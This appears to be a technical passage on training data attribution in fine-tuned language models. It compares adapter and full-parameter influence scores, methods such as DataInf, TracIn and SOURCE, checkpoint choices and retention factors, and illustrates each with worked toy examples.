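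Several methods use adapter gradients to compare fine-tuning examples with one another. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) scores human preference data after fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B with rank-8 adapters. It computes gradients and curvature only for the adapter weights, about 1.2 million parameters or 0.12 percent of the model, on the assumption that these dominate the model's behaviour after training. That assumption is fair for comparing fine-tuning examples, but what the model learned in pretraining is in the other 99.88 percent.

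*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) joins the adapter gradients of each training sequence into one vector, groups the sequences by the direction of these vectors, and trains a separate adapter on each group. *Influcoder* (2026) compares adapter gradients by cosine similarity and ignores the loss on prompt tokens. The adapter is also the right choice for CATT, because Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and ranked only fine-tuning documents.

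Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, devised a cheap way to include curvature in adapter scores. Instead of inverting each layer's damped second-moment matrix, DataInf inverts one matrix for each of the n fine-tuning examples and averages the inverses. With gᵢ for the gradient of example i and λ for the damping, the approximation is

((1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each inverse on the right equals (1/λ)(I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)), so the method needs only dot products between gradients and works without storing the curvature matrix.

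The two sides of the approximation can differ a lot. Suppose that along one direction half of the examples have a squared gradient of 2 and the other half have 0, with λ = 0.1. The exact inverse is 1/1.1 = 0.91, but DataInf averages 1/2.1 and 1/0.1 and gets 5.24. If every example had a squared gradient of 1, both methods would give 0.91. DataInf therefore gives too much weight to directions that only some of the fine-tuning examples use. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for adapters.

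They tested it in three ways:

- **Agreement with the exact formula.** They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four classification tasks with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4, after flipping 20 percent of the training labels. On one task at rank 1, DataInf's correlation with the exact scores was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the gradient dot product. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose.
- **Finding the flipped labels.** DataInf did about as well as the exact formula and far faster, taking 13 seconds for 4,500 scores on one dataset where the exact formula took over three hours.
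- **Finding related examples.** They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on sets of ten kinds of task, with 90 training examples of each, and checked whether the highest-ranked examples were of the same kind as the test question. For maths word problems, 99.9 percent were, compared with 26 percent for the dot product.

All three tests rank only fine-tuning examples. The exact scores in the first test also use only the adapter weights, so agreement with them can't show what the restriction leaves out. The third test uses similarity as a proxy for influence, since Kwon and colleagues did not remove any examples and retrain. They acknowledge that there are few quantitative ways to evaluate influence scores.

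### Turning a fully fine-tuned model into an adapter

Some researchers use adapter methods on models that never had an adapter. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) studied how training on human preferences affects a model's trustworthiness. They fine-tuned all the weights of three Pythia models and Llama-7B, first on preferred answers and then on comparisons between answers. On average, the models' agreement with stereotypes rose by 150 percent and their truthfulness fell by 25 percent.

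They wanted to use DataInf, which suits small layers, to estimate which fine-tuning examples contributed to these changes. So they subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights in each linear layer and applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size. They used the four largest pieces as a rank-4 adapter.

This weakens the case for adapter scores even within the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning also moved the weights in the discarded directions. If full fine-tuning changed the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix by (0.9, 1), a rank-1 adapter would keep only the 1. For the earlier query, with diagonal (2, 1), two fine-tuning examples with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2 and 1 over the full matrix. In the converted adapter they score 0 and 2, even though the first example accounts for nearly half of the change in the weights.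 How much this matters depends on how much of the weight difference the first four pieces contain, which is easy to calculate.

The conversion biases the scores of pretraining documents in the same way a real adapter does. It keeps the four directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights furthest, so a document can score highly only if its gradient resembles that movement.

The conversion also leaves the relative sizes of A and B undetermined. Doubling B and halving A does not change BA or the model's outputs, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that it doubles the gradient for A and halves the gradient for B. In tests on several models and six trained LoRA adapters, changes of this kind left the predictions the same but altered decisions based on gradients, such as which attention heads to remove.

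Kim does not test the division of credit, but a small example shows how it could change. Suppose the query's gradient is 1 in all four positions, a pretraining document's gradient is 1 only in the top right, and a fine-tuning example's gradient is 1 only in the bottom left. With A = (0, 1) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ, the document and the fine-tuning example each score 1. Doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged, but the document now scores 0.25 and the fine-tuning example 4, which raises the fine-tuning share from 50 to 94 percent.

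In ordinary LoRA training, A and B have definite values at each step, and those values determine how far each example moves W. A converted adapter has no such training history, so the analyst must choose how to split the size of each piece between A and B. An exact inverse curvature would cancel the effect of this choice. But the loss is completely flat as the split changes, so the inverse needs damping, which makes the scores depend on the split again. One of Kim's remedies is to balance the two matrices before measuring anything.

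Li and colleagues' totals are unsuitable for dividing credit because of the last step in their analysis. They divide each fine-tuning example's score by the largest absolute score and then average the results, so every total lies between −1 and 1. This discards the original size of the scores, and, as they point out, a low value can mean that a few examples account for most of the effect.

### Keeping only some layers

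Li and colleagues also found that leaving out the first half of the layers hardly changed the results for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. But each score is divided by the largest one, so the results would be the same even if the omission had halved every score. The finding suggests that the later layers preserve the relative pattern of the scores, but it doesn't show how much credit the early layers hold.

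Bao and colleagues tested leaving the attention weights out of EK-FAC influence scores. They trained a small model on the Penn Treebank in a single stage and compared its EK-FAC scores with those from a slower iterative method, which they treated as the truth. For ten queries with 500 candidate sequences each, the average rank correlation was 0.61 with the attention and MLP weights together and 0.52 with the MLP weights alone.

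They report that the attention weights make up 25 percent of the analysed parameters but contribute only 14.5 percent of the influence, and they recommend the MLP-only version as a compromise for large models. But 14.5 percent is also the relative drop in the correlation, from 0.612 to 0.523. If the number comes from that drop, it measures agreement between rankings and is weak evidence of how much credit the attention weights would receive.

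Restricting influence scores to MLP weights is especially risky for models fine-tuned with LoRA, because developers often put adapters only on attention matrices, as *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* does. MLP gradients would then leave out every parameter that fine-tuning trained, and the fine-tuning examples' scores would be based on weights those examples never changed.

Even when fine-tuning updates all the parameters, the effect of scoring only some of them depends on where the model stores what it learned in each stage. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that factual associations are stored mainly in the MLP layers. If the model learned style during fine-tuning mostly through changes to attention, MLP-only scores would favour pretraining, though nobody seems to have measured this.

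Using only the last layer takes even less compute. In the earlier two-layer network, f(x) = u(v·x), the last layer is the single weight u. At the fine-tuned model, where v = (1, 2), gradients for u alone give the pretraining input a score of 3 and the fine-tuning input a score of 6, so fine-tuning's share is 67 percent. Gradients for v alone give each input a score of 1, so the share is 50 percent. With both layers, the share is 64 percent.

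In a language model, the output layer's gradient at each token is the prediction error multiplied by the activations entering the layer. A last-layer score is therefore the similarity of two errors times the similarity of two sets of activations. Those activations depend on every earlier layer, so fine-tuning can change a pretraining document's last-layer score even if it never trains the last layer.

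The choice of layers has the greatest effect when fine-tuning replaces the output layer. As Bao and colleagues point out, the language models that Chen and colleagues analysed had a frozen pretrained encoder with a new linear classifier on top, so fine-tuning trained only the classifier. Pretraining documents get no score if the gradients are taken only for the classifier, because it did not exist during pretraining. With gradients for the encoder alone, fine-tuning examples get credit only for weights they never changed.

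Bao and colleagues exclude the output layer from their scores because the base and fine-tuned models may have different numbers of outputs. They also leave out the embeddings and normalisation layers, and expect this to matter little because all these layers are small and people don't usually think of them as storing knowledge. *Influcoder* drops the output layer and the embeddings too, because they add noise. These choices are sensible for finding the source of a fact, but when dividing credit, leaving out a new classifier omits the only part of the model that came entirely from the fine-tuning data.

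### Comparing adapter scores with full-parameter scores

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make one of the few comparisons of the two kinds of score. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful ones, prompted it to give harmful answers, and tried to trace these to the harmful training examples. They did this once with rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and once with full fine-tuning.

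LESS compresses gradients, adjusts them with Adam's running averages and compares them by cosine similarity. When the model was fine-tuned with adapters, 85 percent of the 100 examples LESS ranked highest were harmful. With full fine-tuning and gradients for all the weights, the figure was 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for a random ranking, and the calculation took 140 hours instead of the half hour or so it took with adapters. DataInf and the standard influence formula ran out of memory on the full model.

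The gap fits the paper's view that an example's signal is spread thinly over billions of weights and gets lost in noise. However, the two scores come from different fine-tuned models, trained with different batch sizes. Elsewhere the paper reports 43 percent for what appears to be the same adapter test, so the size of the gap is uncertain too. When the paper's method, which uses activations and their gradients instead of weight gradients, was applied to both models, nearly all of the 100 highest-ranked examples for each were harmful. That makes it less likely that the fully fine-tuned model was just harder to trace.

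The comparison ranks only fine-tuning data, for which adapter gradients are the right choice anyway. To measure the effect on credit, one could score the same pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples twice on a single LoRA-tuned model with the same query, first using gradients for A and B and then using gradients for the merged matrix W. Any change in the fine-tuning share would come from the choice of parameters.

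## Taking gradients from the base model, the fine-tuned model or an average

An influence score multiplies a query gradient, an inverse curvature and an example gradient, and these three don't have to come from the same checkpoint. An analyst with both the base model θ_p and the fine-tuned model θ_f can compute each factor from either one, which gives eight combinations even before choosing the data for the curvature.

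The two retraining counterfactuals largely determine where to take each gradient. The query gradient should come from θ_f for both corpora, because the question concerns the fine-tuned model's output. The example gradient should reflect how the example moved the parameters when the model trained on it. For a pretraining document, it should therefore come from a pretraining checkpoint, usually θ_p. For a fine-tuning example, it should come from the points that fine-tuning passed through between θ_p and θ_f. The curvature should be that of the loss the model was minimising when it trained on the example. The score for a pretraining document also needs a retention factor.

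| Query gradient | Example gradient | Curvature | What the combination assumes | Data it can rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_f | θ_f | Fine-tuning loss at θ_f | Fine-tuning ended near a minimum of its loss | Fine-tuning examples |
| θ_f | θ_f | Pretraining loss or a mixture, at θ_f | One training set produced θ_f in a single stage | Both corpora, but only by how the finished model would respond to more training on them |
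| θ_p | θ_p | Pretraining loss at θ_p | Fine-tuning changes neither the query gradient nor a document's effect | Pretraining documents, for the base model's output |
| θ_f | θ_p | Pretraining loss at θ_p | Every small change in the base model survives fine-tuning in full | Pretraining documents |
| θ_f | θ_p | Pretraining loss at θ_p, plus a retention factor from the fine-tuning loss | The fine-tuned model stays close to the base model | Pretraining documents, on a scale that allows comparison with fine-tuning examples |
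| Each checkpoint in turn | The same checkpoint | None | Later training doesn't alter the effect of an earlier step | Both corpora, if each example counts only at checkpoints from its own stage |
| θ_f | Average over a segment of training | Average over the same segment | Gradients and curvature stay about constant within a segment | Both corpora |

The combination of the query gradient from θ_p and the example gradients from θ_f is missing because it makes no sense. It would measure how later training on an example changes an earlier model's output.

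### Base-model gradients for documents, fine-tuned gradients for the query

The largest published use of the fourth row is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines which pretraining documents influence a model's answers to maths problems, and whether these differ from the documents that influence its factual answers. It uses Cohere's Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version with supervised instruction tuning.

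The fine-tuned models follow instructions much better, so the researchers used them to generate the answers and to compute the query gradients. They used the base models for the document gradients and the EK-FAC curvature. They estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents spread evenly through pretraining, and they kept only the MLP weights.

The researchers used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple linear equations. They scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, and divided each score by the answer's information content (the negative logarithm of its probability) to compare answers of different lengths.

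A document's influence on one reasoning question usually predicted its influence on other questions of the same type, but this was rarely true of factual questions. For the 7B model, the 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions and 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. For the 35B model, they contained the answer to 30 percent of factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them, instead of looking up answers.

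Ruis and colleagues assume the curvature correction for the fine-tuning stage is the identity matrix. In the two-stage formula, this sets the retention factor R to I, as if fine-tuning preserved every small change in the base model. The document in the one-parameter example then scores 0.4, twice its true effect of 0.2.

Leaving out retention can reorder the documents because retention varies by direction. If fine-tuning halved the effect of every document, the ranking would not change. In the earlier two-direction example, fine-tuning retained 17 percent of a change along the prose direction and 2 percent along the chat direction. The pretraining document scored 0.80 before retention, with 0.30 from prose and 0.50 from chat. Suppose a second document scores 0.60, all from prose. It ranks below the first document when R is the identity, but after retention it scores 0.10 and the first scores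 0.06.

The assumption therefore favours documents that resemble what fine-tuning taught. Instruction tuning often teaches a model to lay out its working in steps, so the method may overstate the influence of documents with worked solutions. Ruis and colleagues found that formatting explains some of the correlation between reasoning questions, but they attribute most of it to the reasoning procedure. When they repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. Formatting is therefore unlikely to have produced the main result, although this control doesn't test the identity assumption itself.

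They ignored the fine-tuning data, citing earlier work which found that supervised fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. They list this omission as a limitation. Their scores can rank pretraining documents, but they don't show how much credit each stage should get.

Scoring the fine-tuning data the same way would not fill the gap. In the two-layer example, the query's features at the fine-tuned model are (3, 1, 1). The base model's features are (1, 1, 0) for the pretraining input and (0, 0, 1) for the fine-tuning input, so the similarities are 4 and 1. Fine-tuning's share is 20 percent, compared with 64 percent when all the features come from the fine-tuned model. The base model's first layer doesn't yet respond to the fine-tuning input, so gradients from θ_p omit the overlap that develops as the model trains on it.

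The researchers also ran a removal test in a different setting, where they removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7B model and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC to score fine-tuning documents, but provides little evidence about whether documents scored at the base model affect a fine-tuned model as predicted.

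### Averaging over checkpoints

Instead of choosing between the base and fine-tuned models, one can use both. TracIn does this, starting from the observation that each training step changes the query's output a little. If a step used example z, the change is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the query gradient and the example gradient at that moment. Adding up these changes over all the steps that used z gives its total contribution. In practice, TracIn approximates this total with a few checkpoints:

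score(z) = −Σ_i η_i ∇f(θ_i)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_i)

Here θ_i is the i-th checkpoint and η_i is its learning rate.

This approach replaces the gradient at the step that used the example with the gradient at a nearby checkpoint. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested a similar substitution in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They measure influence by how much a training step on an example moves the model towards its final parameters. They retrained three 1,000-step stretches of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, saving the parameters at every step, and compared the exact values with those from ordinary checkpoints. The rank correlation was 0.59 near the start of pretraining, 0.81 after 10,000 steps and 0.95 after 100,000 steps. Checkpoints are therefore poor substitutes when the model is changing quickly, as it may be in the first steps of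 fine-tuning.

The spacing of the checkpoints also affects the average. The Pythia models have 154 public checkpoints, 11 of them from the first 512 of 143,000 steps. An unweighted average would give those steps 7 percent of the weight, although they make up less than half a percent of training. The ranking of training examples can depend on this weighting. When Nishida and colleagues scored training examples by gradient alignment with a set of science texts, science examples were heavily overrepresented among the top scores early in pretraining, but less so later.

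With two stages, the sum also counts a pretraining document at fine-tuning checkpoints, when the model was no longer training on it. In the one-parameter example, the document scores 0.4 at the base model and −0.6 at the fine-tuned model, so the average is −0.1, which still has the wrong sign. Counting the document only at the base model gives the right sign but leaves out retention.

Averaging scores and averaging gradients can also give different results. In the two-layer example, the query's similarities to the pretraining and fine-tuning inputs are 2 and 1 at the base model, and 4 and 7 at the fine-tuned model, so the average scores are 3 and 4. If we average the gradient features first, we get (2, 1, 1) for the query, (1, 1, 0) for the pretraining input and (1, 0, 1) for the fine-tuning input, and both similarities are 3.

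For two checkpoints, the average score exceeds the dot product of the average gradients by a quarter of the dot product of the changes in the two gradients between checkpoints. In the toy model, the features of the query and the fine-tuning input both changed by (2, 0, 0), so the difference is 4/4 = 1. The pretraining input's features didn't change, so its difference is zero. Averaging scores therefore gives extra credit to examples whose gradients moved in the same direction as the query's. Here these are the fine-tuning examples, and the same could well happen in a language model.

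Evidence that averaging improves scores is modest. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on paintings from the ArtBench dataset. They compared methods by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining, expressed as a percentage. On held-out paintings in two styles, TracIn averaged over several checkpoints scored 17.8 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for a dot product of gradients at the final checkpoint. On newly generated images, the scores were 13.9 and 10.2 percent.

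TRAK, which includes a curvature correction, reached 27.3 and 20.0 percent with only the final checkpoint, so the correction mattered more than averaging. Zheng and colleagues also found that the final checkpoint was best for their own variant, D-TRAK, but not for TRAK. Finding the best checkpoint requires computing all the scores many times and comparing them with retrained models. These results concern only rankings within the fine-tuning data. The same is true of DDA, a method described in the next section that averages over fine-tuning epochs.

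### SOURCE: scoring each stage separately

TracIn has no retention factor, and the two-stage formula of Bao and colleagues gets one by assuming a penalty on distance from the base model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the training process. Its method, SOURCE, approximates the exact expression for stochastic gradient descent, in which every later step alters the effect of an earlier one.

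For a model with one pretraining stage and one fine-tuning stage, it works as follows:

1. Divide training into segments. The simplest division is one segment for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, but either stage can have several.
2. Within each segment, average the example's gradient over the saved checkpoints to get g, and average the curvature to get H.
3. Multiply the segment's average learning rate by its number of steps to get T, the amount of training it contains.
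4. Calculate how far extra weight on the example would move the parameters by the end of its own segment.
5. Multiply this shift by the share that survives each later segment.
6. Take the dot product with the query gradient at θ_f.

With subscript 1 for pretraining and 2 for fine-tuning, the scores are

pretraining document: −∇f(θ_f)ᵀ e^(−T₂H₂) (I − e^(−T₁H₁)) H₁⁻¹ g₁

fine-tuning example: −∇f(θ_f)ᵀ (I − e^(−T₂H₂)) H₂⁻¹ g₂

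Both are rates per unit of weight.

If pretraining lasted long enough for e^(−T₁H₁) to vanish, the document's score is its ordinary pretraining influence multiplied by the retention factor e^(−T₂H₂).

The factor (I − e^(−TH))H⁻¹ replaces the inverse curvature. It is close to the ordinary inverse where the curvature is high, but approaches T where the curvature is low, because the model can move only so far in the training time. With T = 3 and a curvature of 0.01, the ordinary inverse is 100 but this factor is 2.96. A direction that the fine-tuning data hardly constrain therefore can't dominate the score, as it could in the curvature examples with little damping. Bae and colleagues show that the factor behaves much like an inverse with damping 1/T, so the length of training sets the damping instead of the analyst.

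SOURCE assumes that the gradients and curvature are steady within each segment and that their random variation is independent across steps. Using more segments makes the first assumption more realistic but requires more checkpoints and computation.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with networks of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They usually saved six checkpoints and grouped them into three segments. They compared methods by the linear datamodeling score, using 100 random subsets of the data for each task. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE agreed with retraining better than influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a comparison of internal representations. When they averaged the scores over ten runs, SOURCE was best on every task except the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

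They ran two more tests designed to make the ordinary influence formula fail. In one, they trained networks for only three epochs on partly corrupted data. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had beaten TracIn on networks trained close to convergence.

In the other test, the researchers trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, and attributed the final model's behaviour on the second kind of data to examples from the first. One pair of datasets came from RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits at five angles. The first stage used four of the angles and the second stage used the fifth. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the researchers pooled the data for them. SOURCE used one segment per stage and did better. Across the two designed tests, its single-run scores typically beat even the ten-run averages of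 the other methods.

They also removed each method's highest-ranked examples and retrained the network to see whether it would then misclassify a test image. Removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest caused misclassification more often than removing those chosen by the other methods, and the difference was larger when there were two training stages.

Bae and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that passing early effects through later training improves scores for first-stage data. But they scored only the first stage, so they never compared the two stages' totals. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which would stay the same if every first-stage score were ten times too large. They also used small image models, and their first stage had four times as many kinds of data as the second, a far smaller imbalance than the one between web-scale pretraining and a thousand instructions.

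When there is only one training stage, SOURCE can have little advantage over scores from the final checkpoint. EleutherAI reproduced the language-modelling experiment by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on 4,656 documents for three epochs. Its model page, *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*, reports an average rank correlation with retraining of 0.476 for SOURCE and 0.468 for ordinary EK-FAC scores at the final checkpoint. Each figure has a margin of 0.015, so the two are effectively tied. The test covered only the fine-tuning documents, not GPT-2's pretraining data.

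### Every choice applied to the one-parameter example

In the one-parameter example, fine-tuning takes the parameter from 0 to 1, with T = 0.69. A score at a single checkpoint is the signed distance from the parameter to the example's target. The target is 0.4 for the pretraining document and 2 for the fine-tuning example. The shares in the table count only positive scores.

| Method | Document | Fine-tuning example | Fine-tuning share | Checkpoints needed |
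|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect (retraining) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 78% | None, but requires rerunning training |
| Everything at the fine-tuned model | −0.60 | 1.00 | 100% | θ_f |
| Everything at the base model | 0.40 | 2.00 | 83% | θ_p |
| Mixed design | 0.40 | Not scored | Undefined | θ_p and θ_f |
| Average of the two checkpoints' scores | −0.10 | 1.50 | 100% | θ_p and θ_f |
| Segment method (SOURCE) | 0.20 | 0.72 | 78% | θ_p, θ_f and several between them |

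At T = 1, base-model gradients give a share close to the true one, but both scores are too high, the document's by a factor of 2 and the fine-tuning example's by a factor of 2.9. The share they give is the same however long fine-tuning lasts, because the base model doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The fine-tuning example's true share rises from 33 percent at T = 0.1 to 83 percent at T = 1 and 94 percent at T = 3. Base-model gradients therefore give fine-tuning data too much credit when fine-tuning is short and too little when it is long.

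The segment method scores the document correctly because pretraining converged and the retention factor is exactly e^(−0.69) = 0.5. For the fine-tuning example, the average distance to the target during fine-tuning is 1.44. Multiplying this by 1 − e^(−0.69) = 0.5 gives 0.72.

The small error comes from treating the example's gradient as constant. The gradient is largest at the start of fine-tuning, and later steps erase more of the early changes than of the later ones. The method multiplies the average gradient by the average retention, so it slightly overstates the effect. With T = 3 the error is much larger, because the gradient shrinks further. Using one segment gives an estimate of 0.60, when the true effect is 0.30. Dividing fine-tuning into two equal segments reduces the estimate to 0.36.

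Averaging can also go wrong in pretraining. Suppose the parameter started pretraining at −2, and an analyst puts a checkpoint from the start in the same segment as the base model. The document's distance to the parameter is 2.4 at the start and 0.4 at the end. The average is 1.4, which gives a score of 0.7, more than three times the true effect. Giving early pretraining its own segment fixes this, because later pretraining erases almost all of the early effect and the retention factor removes the erased part from the score.

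### Can scores from different checkpoints be compared?

All but the single-checkpoint methods combine quantities from different points in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* argues against comparing influence scores this way. One could measure the effect of rewriting a fine-tuning example's response by training a model on each version of the data and comparing the example's scores in the two models. The paper rejects this because the query gradient, the curvature and the example's gradient would all differ between the models, so a difference in scores couldn't be attributed to the rewriting. It adds that the sizes of the two scores aren't directly comparable either.

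In a second analysis, the paper compares the original and rewritten responses at many checkpoints, using the same kind of sampling as Lee and colleagues. It then tracks whether the difference between the responses persists through training, without comparing raw values across checkpoints.

This objection applies to dividing credit by scoring each corpus at the end of its own stage. In the one-parameter example, the document would score 0.4 at the base model and the fine-tuning example would score 1 at the fine-tuned model, which would give fine-tuning 71 percent of the credit. But the 0.4 describes a change in the base model's output and the 1 describes a change in the fine-tuned model's output, so the percentage has no clear meaning.

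The segment method and the two-stage formula largely avoid the problem. They use the same query gradient for both corpora, and the retention factor converts a shift in the base model into a shift in the fine-tuned model. Both scores therefore estimate a change in the same output, so they are comparable, though only to the extent that the retention factor is accurate. The paper's example also concerns two alternative fine-tuned models, neither of which came before the other, so no retention factor could connect them.

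Choosing a different endpoint can change the results substantially, even within pretraining. Nishida and colleagues' measure compares each training step with the direction from the current parameters to the final ones. To test how much the endpoint matters, they replaced the final checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, at step 143,000, with earlier ones. They scored 1,000 examples from each of five points in training and compared the rankings with those from the final checkpoint.

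| Endpoint (training step) | Average rank correlation with original scores | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% |
| 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% |
| 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% |
| 140,000 | 1.00 | 97% |

The design makes the negative correlations likely. The five points ranged from step 10,000 to step 130,000, so four of them came after the 30,000-step endpoint. At those four points, the direction to the endpoint leads back towards parameters that training had already left. The result for the 120,000-step endpoint is more informative because only one of the five points came after it, but about a third of the top examples still differed.

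Nishida and colleagues didn't study fine-tuning, and their measure doesn't involve a query, so these numbers don't predict how much a ranking would change between θ_p and θ_f. But the geometry suggests that the choice of endpoint should matter most for the last documents the model read before fine-tuning. Early in pretraining, the model is far from both endpoints, so the directions to θ_p and θ_f are nearly the same. Near the end, the remaining distance to θ_p is short, and the step from θ_p to θ_f can be a large part of the distance to θ_f, so the two directions can differ more.

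### Costs and what must be saved

Document gradients usually take the most computation. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single query would take about as much computation as pretraining. They scored a sample of the documents and processed all the queries together, which meant keeping every query gradient in memory. Even with compressed gradients, they could handle only about 80 queries. The curvature approximation had more than 300 billion entries for the two models, but the document gradients still took longer to compute.

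With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes C times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, so the standard setup with six checkpoints takes six times as much. Bae and colleagues also describe a version that averages the parameters within each segment and computes gradients and curvature once at the average. The computation then grows with the number of segments instead of checkpoints, so three segments take three times as much as EK-FAC influence functions.

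A two-stage analysis could replace the identity assumption with an estimated retention factor without adding much compute. An analyst could compute the pretraining documents' gradients only at the base model, as Ruis and colleagues did. The extra work would be estimating the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and scoring the fine-tuning examples at a few checkpoints, and both use far less text than the pretraining sample contains.

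Missing records are often a bigger obstacle than computation. Someone who has only θ_f can't use any method that separates the stages, but someone who also has θ_p can use the mixed design, the two-stage formula or a simple version of SOURCE that averages the fine-tuning gradients over the two checkpoints. In the one-parameter example, this version of SOURCE gives the fine-tuning example a score of 0.75.

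SOURCE also needs the learning rate and the number of steps, because they determine T. If an analyst guessed T = 1 in the example when the true value was 0.69, the simple version would give fine-tuning 87 percent of the credit instead of 79 percent.

For models trained with Adam, the calculation should also include the optimiser's scaling of each parameter. For this purpose, EleutherAI saved the full optimiser state with the parameters at the start of its GPT-2 run and every 291 steps after that. Without those files, an analyst must estimate the scaling from data or treat the updates as plain gradient steps, which changes how much of a pretraining document's effect appears to survive.

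## Measuring the output relative to the base model

So far the output function has been the log-probability of an answer under the fine-tuned model. Someone auditing a fine-tuning run may care more about how that number differs from the base model's. The base-relative output is

g = log p(y | x; θ_f) − log p(y | x; θ_p)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. If fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.9, g is 3.8. If it raises another answer's probability from 0.89 to 0.9, g is about 0.01. The fine-tuned model is equally likely to give either answer, but fine-tuning made a real difference to only one of them.

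*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to find what a model learned in fine-tuning. It takes the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' logits for each token in many contexts, then combines these differences into a ranking of tokens. This needs no training examples, so it can't show which examples caused the change. Identifying them requires knowing how each example's weight affects g.

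### Why an output changed

A fine-tuning example can't affect θ_p, because pretraining ended before the model saw it. The base model's term in g is therefore a constant for that example. The gradient of g with respect to θ_f is still the query gradient ∇f(θ_f), so the example's score doesn't change. Subtracting the base model's log-probability won't lower the scores of fine-tuning examples for an answer that fine-tuning barely affected, or correct any error in those scores.

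A pretraining document affects both terms. Its effect on g is its effect on the fine-tuned model's output minus its effect on the base model's output. With the two-stage formula of Bao and colleagues, this becomes

score(z) = −[R ∇f(θ_f) − ∇f(θ_p)]ᵀ H_p⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_p)

If fine-tuning preserved every small change (R = I) and left the query gradient unchanged, the bracket would be zero and no document would affect g.

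In the one-parameter example, fine-tuning moves the parameter from 0 to 1 and halves any small change to the starting point. The table adds two more pretraining documents, with targets 3 and −1.

| Example | Effect on base output | Effect on fine-tuned output | Effect on the change | Score at θ_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, target 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Document, target 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 2.00 |
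| Document, target −1 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| Fine-tuning example, target 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The document with target 0.4 supports the output (+0.2) but opposes the change (−0.2), because it had already moved the base model towards the final answer and left less for fine-tuning to change. The document with target −1 opposes the output but supports the change. Similarly, a web page on which nobody apologises makes a model less likely to apologise, both before and after fine-tuning, but increases the change that fine-tuning has to make. If developers paid publishers for their positive influence on the change, they would pay for pages that made the answer less likely.

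Single-checkpoint scores do not measure a document's effect on the change. The score at the fine-tuned model has the same sign as that effect for the document with target 0.4, but the wrong sign for the other two documents.

### Adding up the steps of fine-tuning

Another way to explain the change is to add it up step by step, as TracIn does, but over the fine-tuning steps alone:

f(θ_f) − f(θ_p) ≈ −Σ_k η_k ∇f(θ_k)ᵀ ḡ_k

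Here ḡ_k is the average gradient of the examples in batch k. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the result a completeness property because the examples' contributions add up to the full difference in output. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the training set as causally responsible for the entire change in test loss between the initial and final parameters.

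Every fine-tuning batch contains only fine-tuning examples, so the sum attributes all of the change to them by construction. In the one-parameter example, the 69 steps add up to 1, the full distance from θ_p to θ_f. Deleting the fine-tuning data would undo all of that change, but slightly raising the weight of all the fine-tuning examples moves the final parameter by only 0.69 per unit of added weight.

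The sum is accurate only if the steps are small or the output is close to linear. Suppose the output function were θ² instead of θ. The true change would still be 1, and the sum over the 69 steps would be 0.985. But an analyst who multiplied the query gradient at a single checkpoint by the total movement would get 0 using the base model and 2 using the fine-tuned model. The average of the two happens to be exactly 1 because the gradient of θ² changes at a constant rate. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one can check the approximation directly by comparing the actual change in loss at a step with the predicted change.

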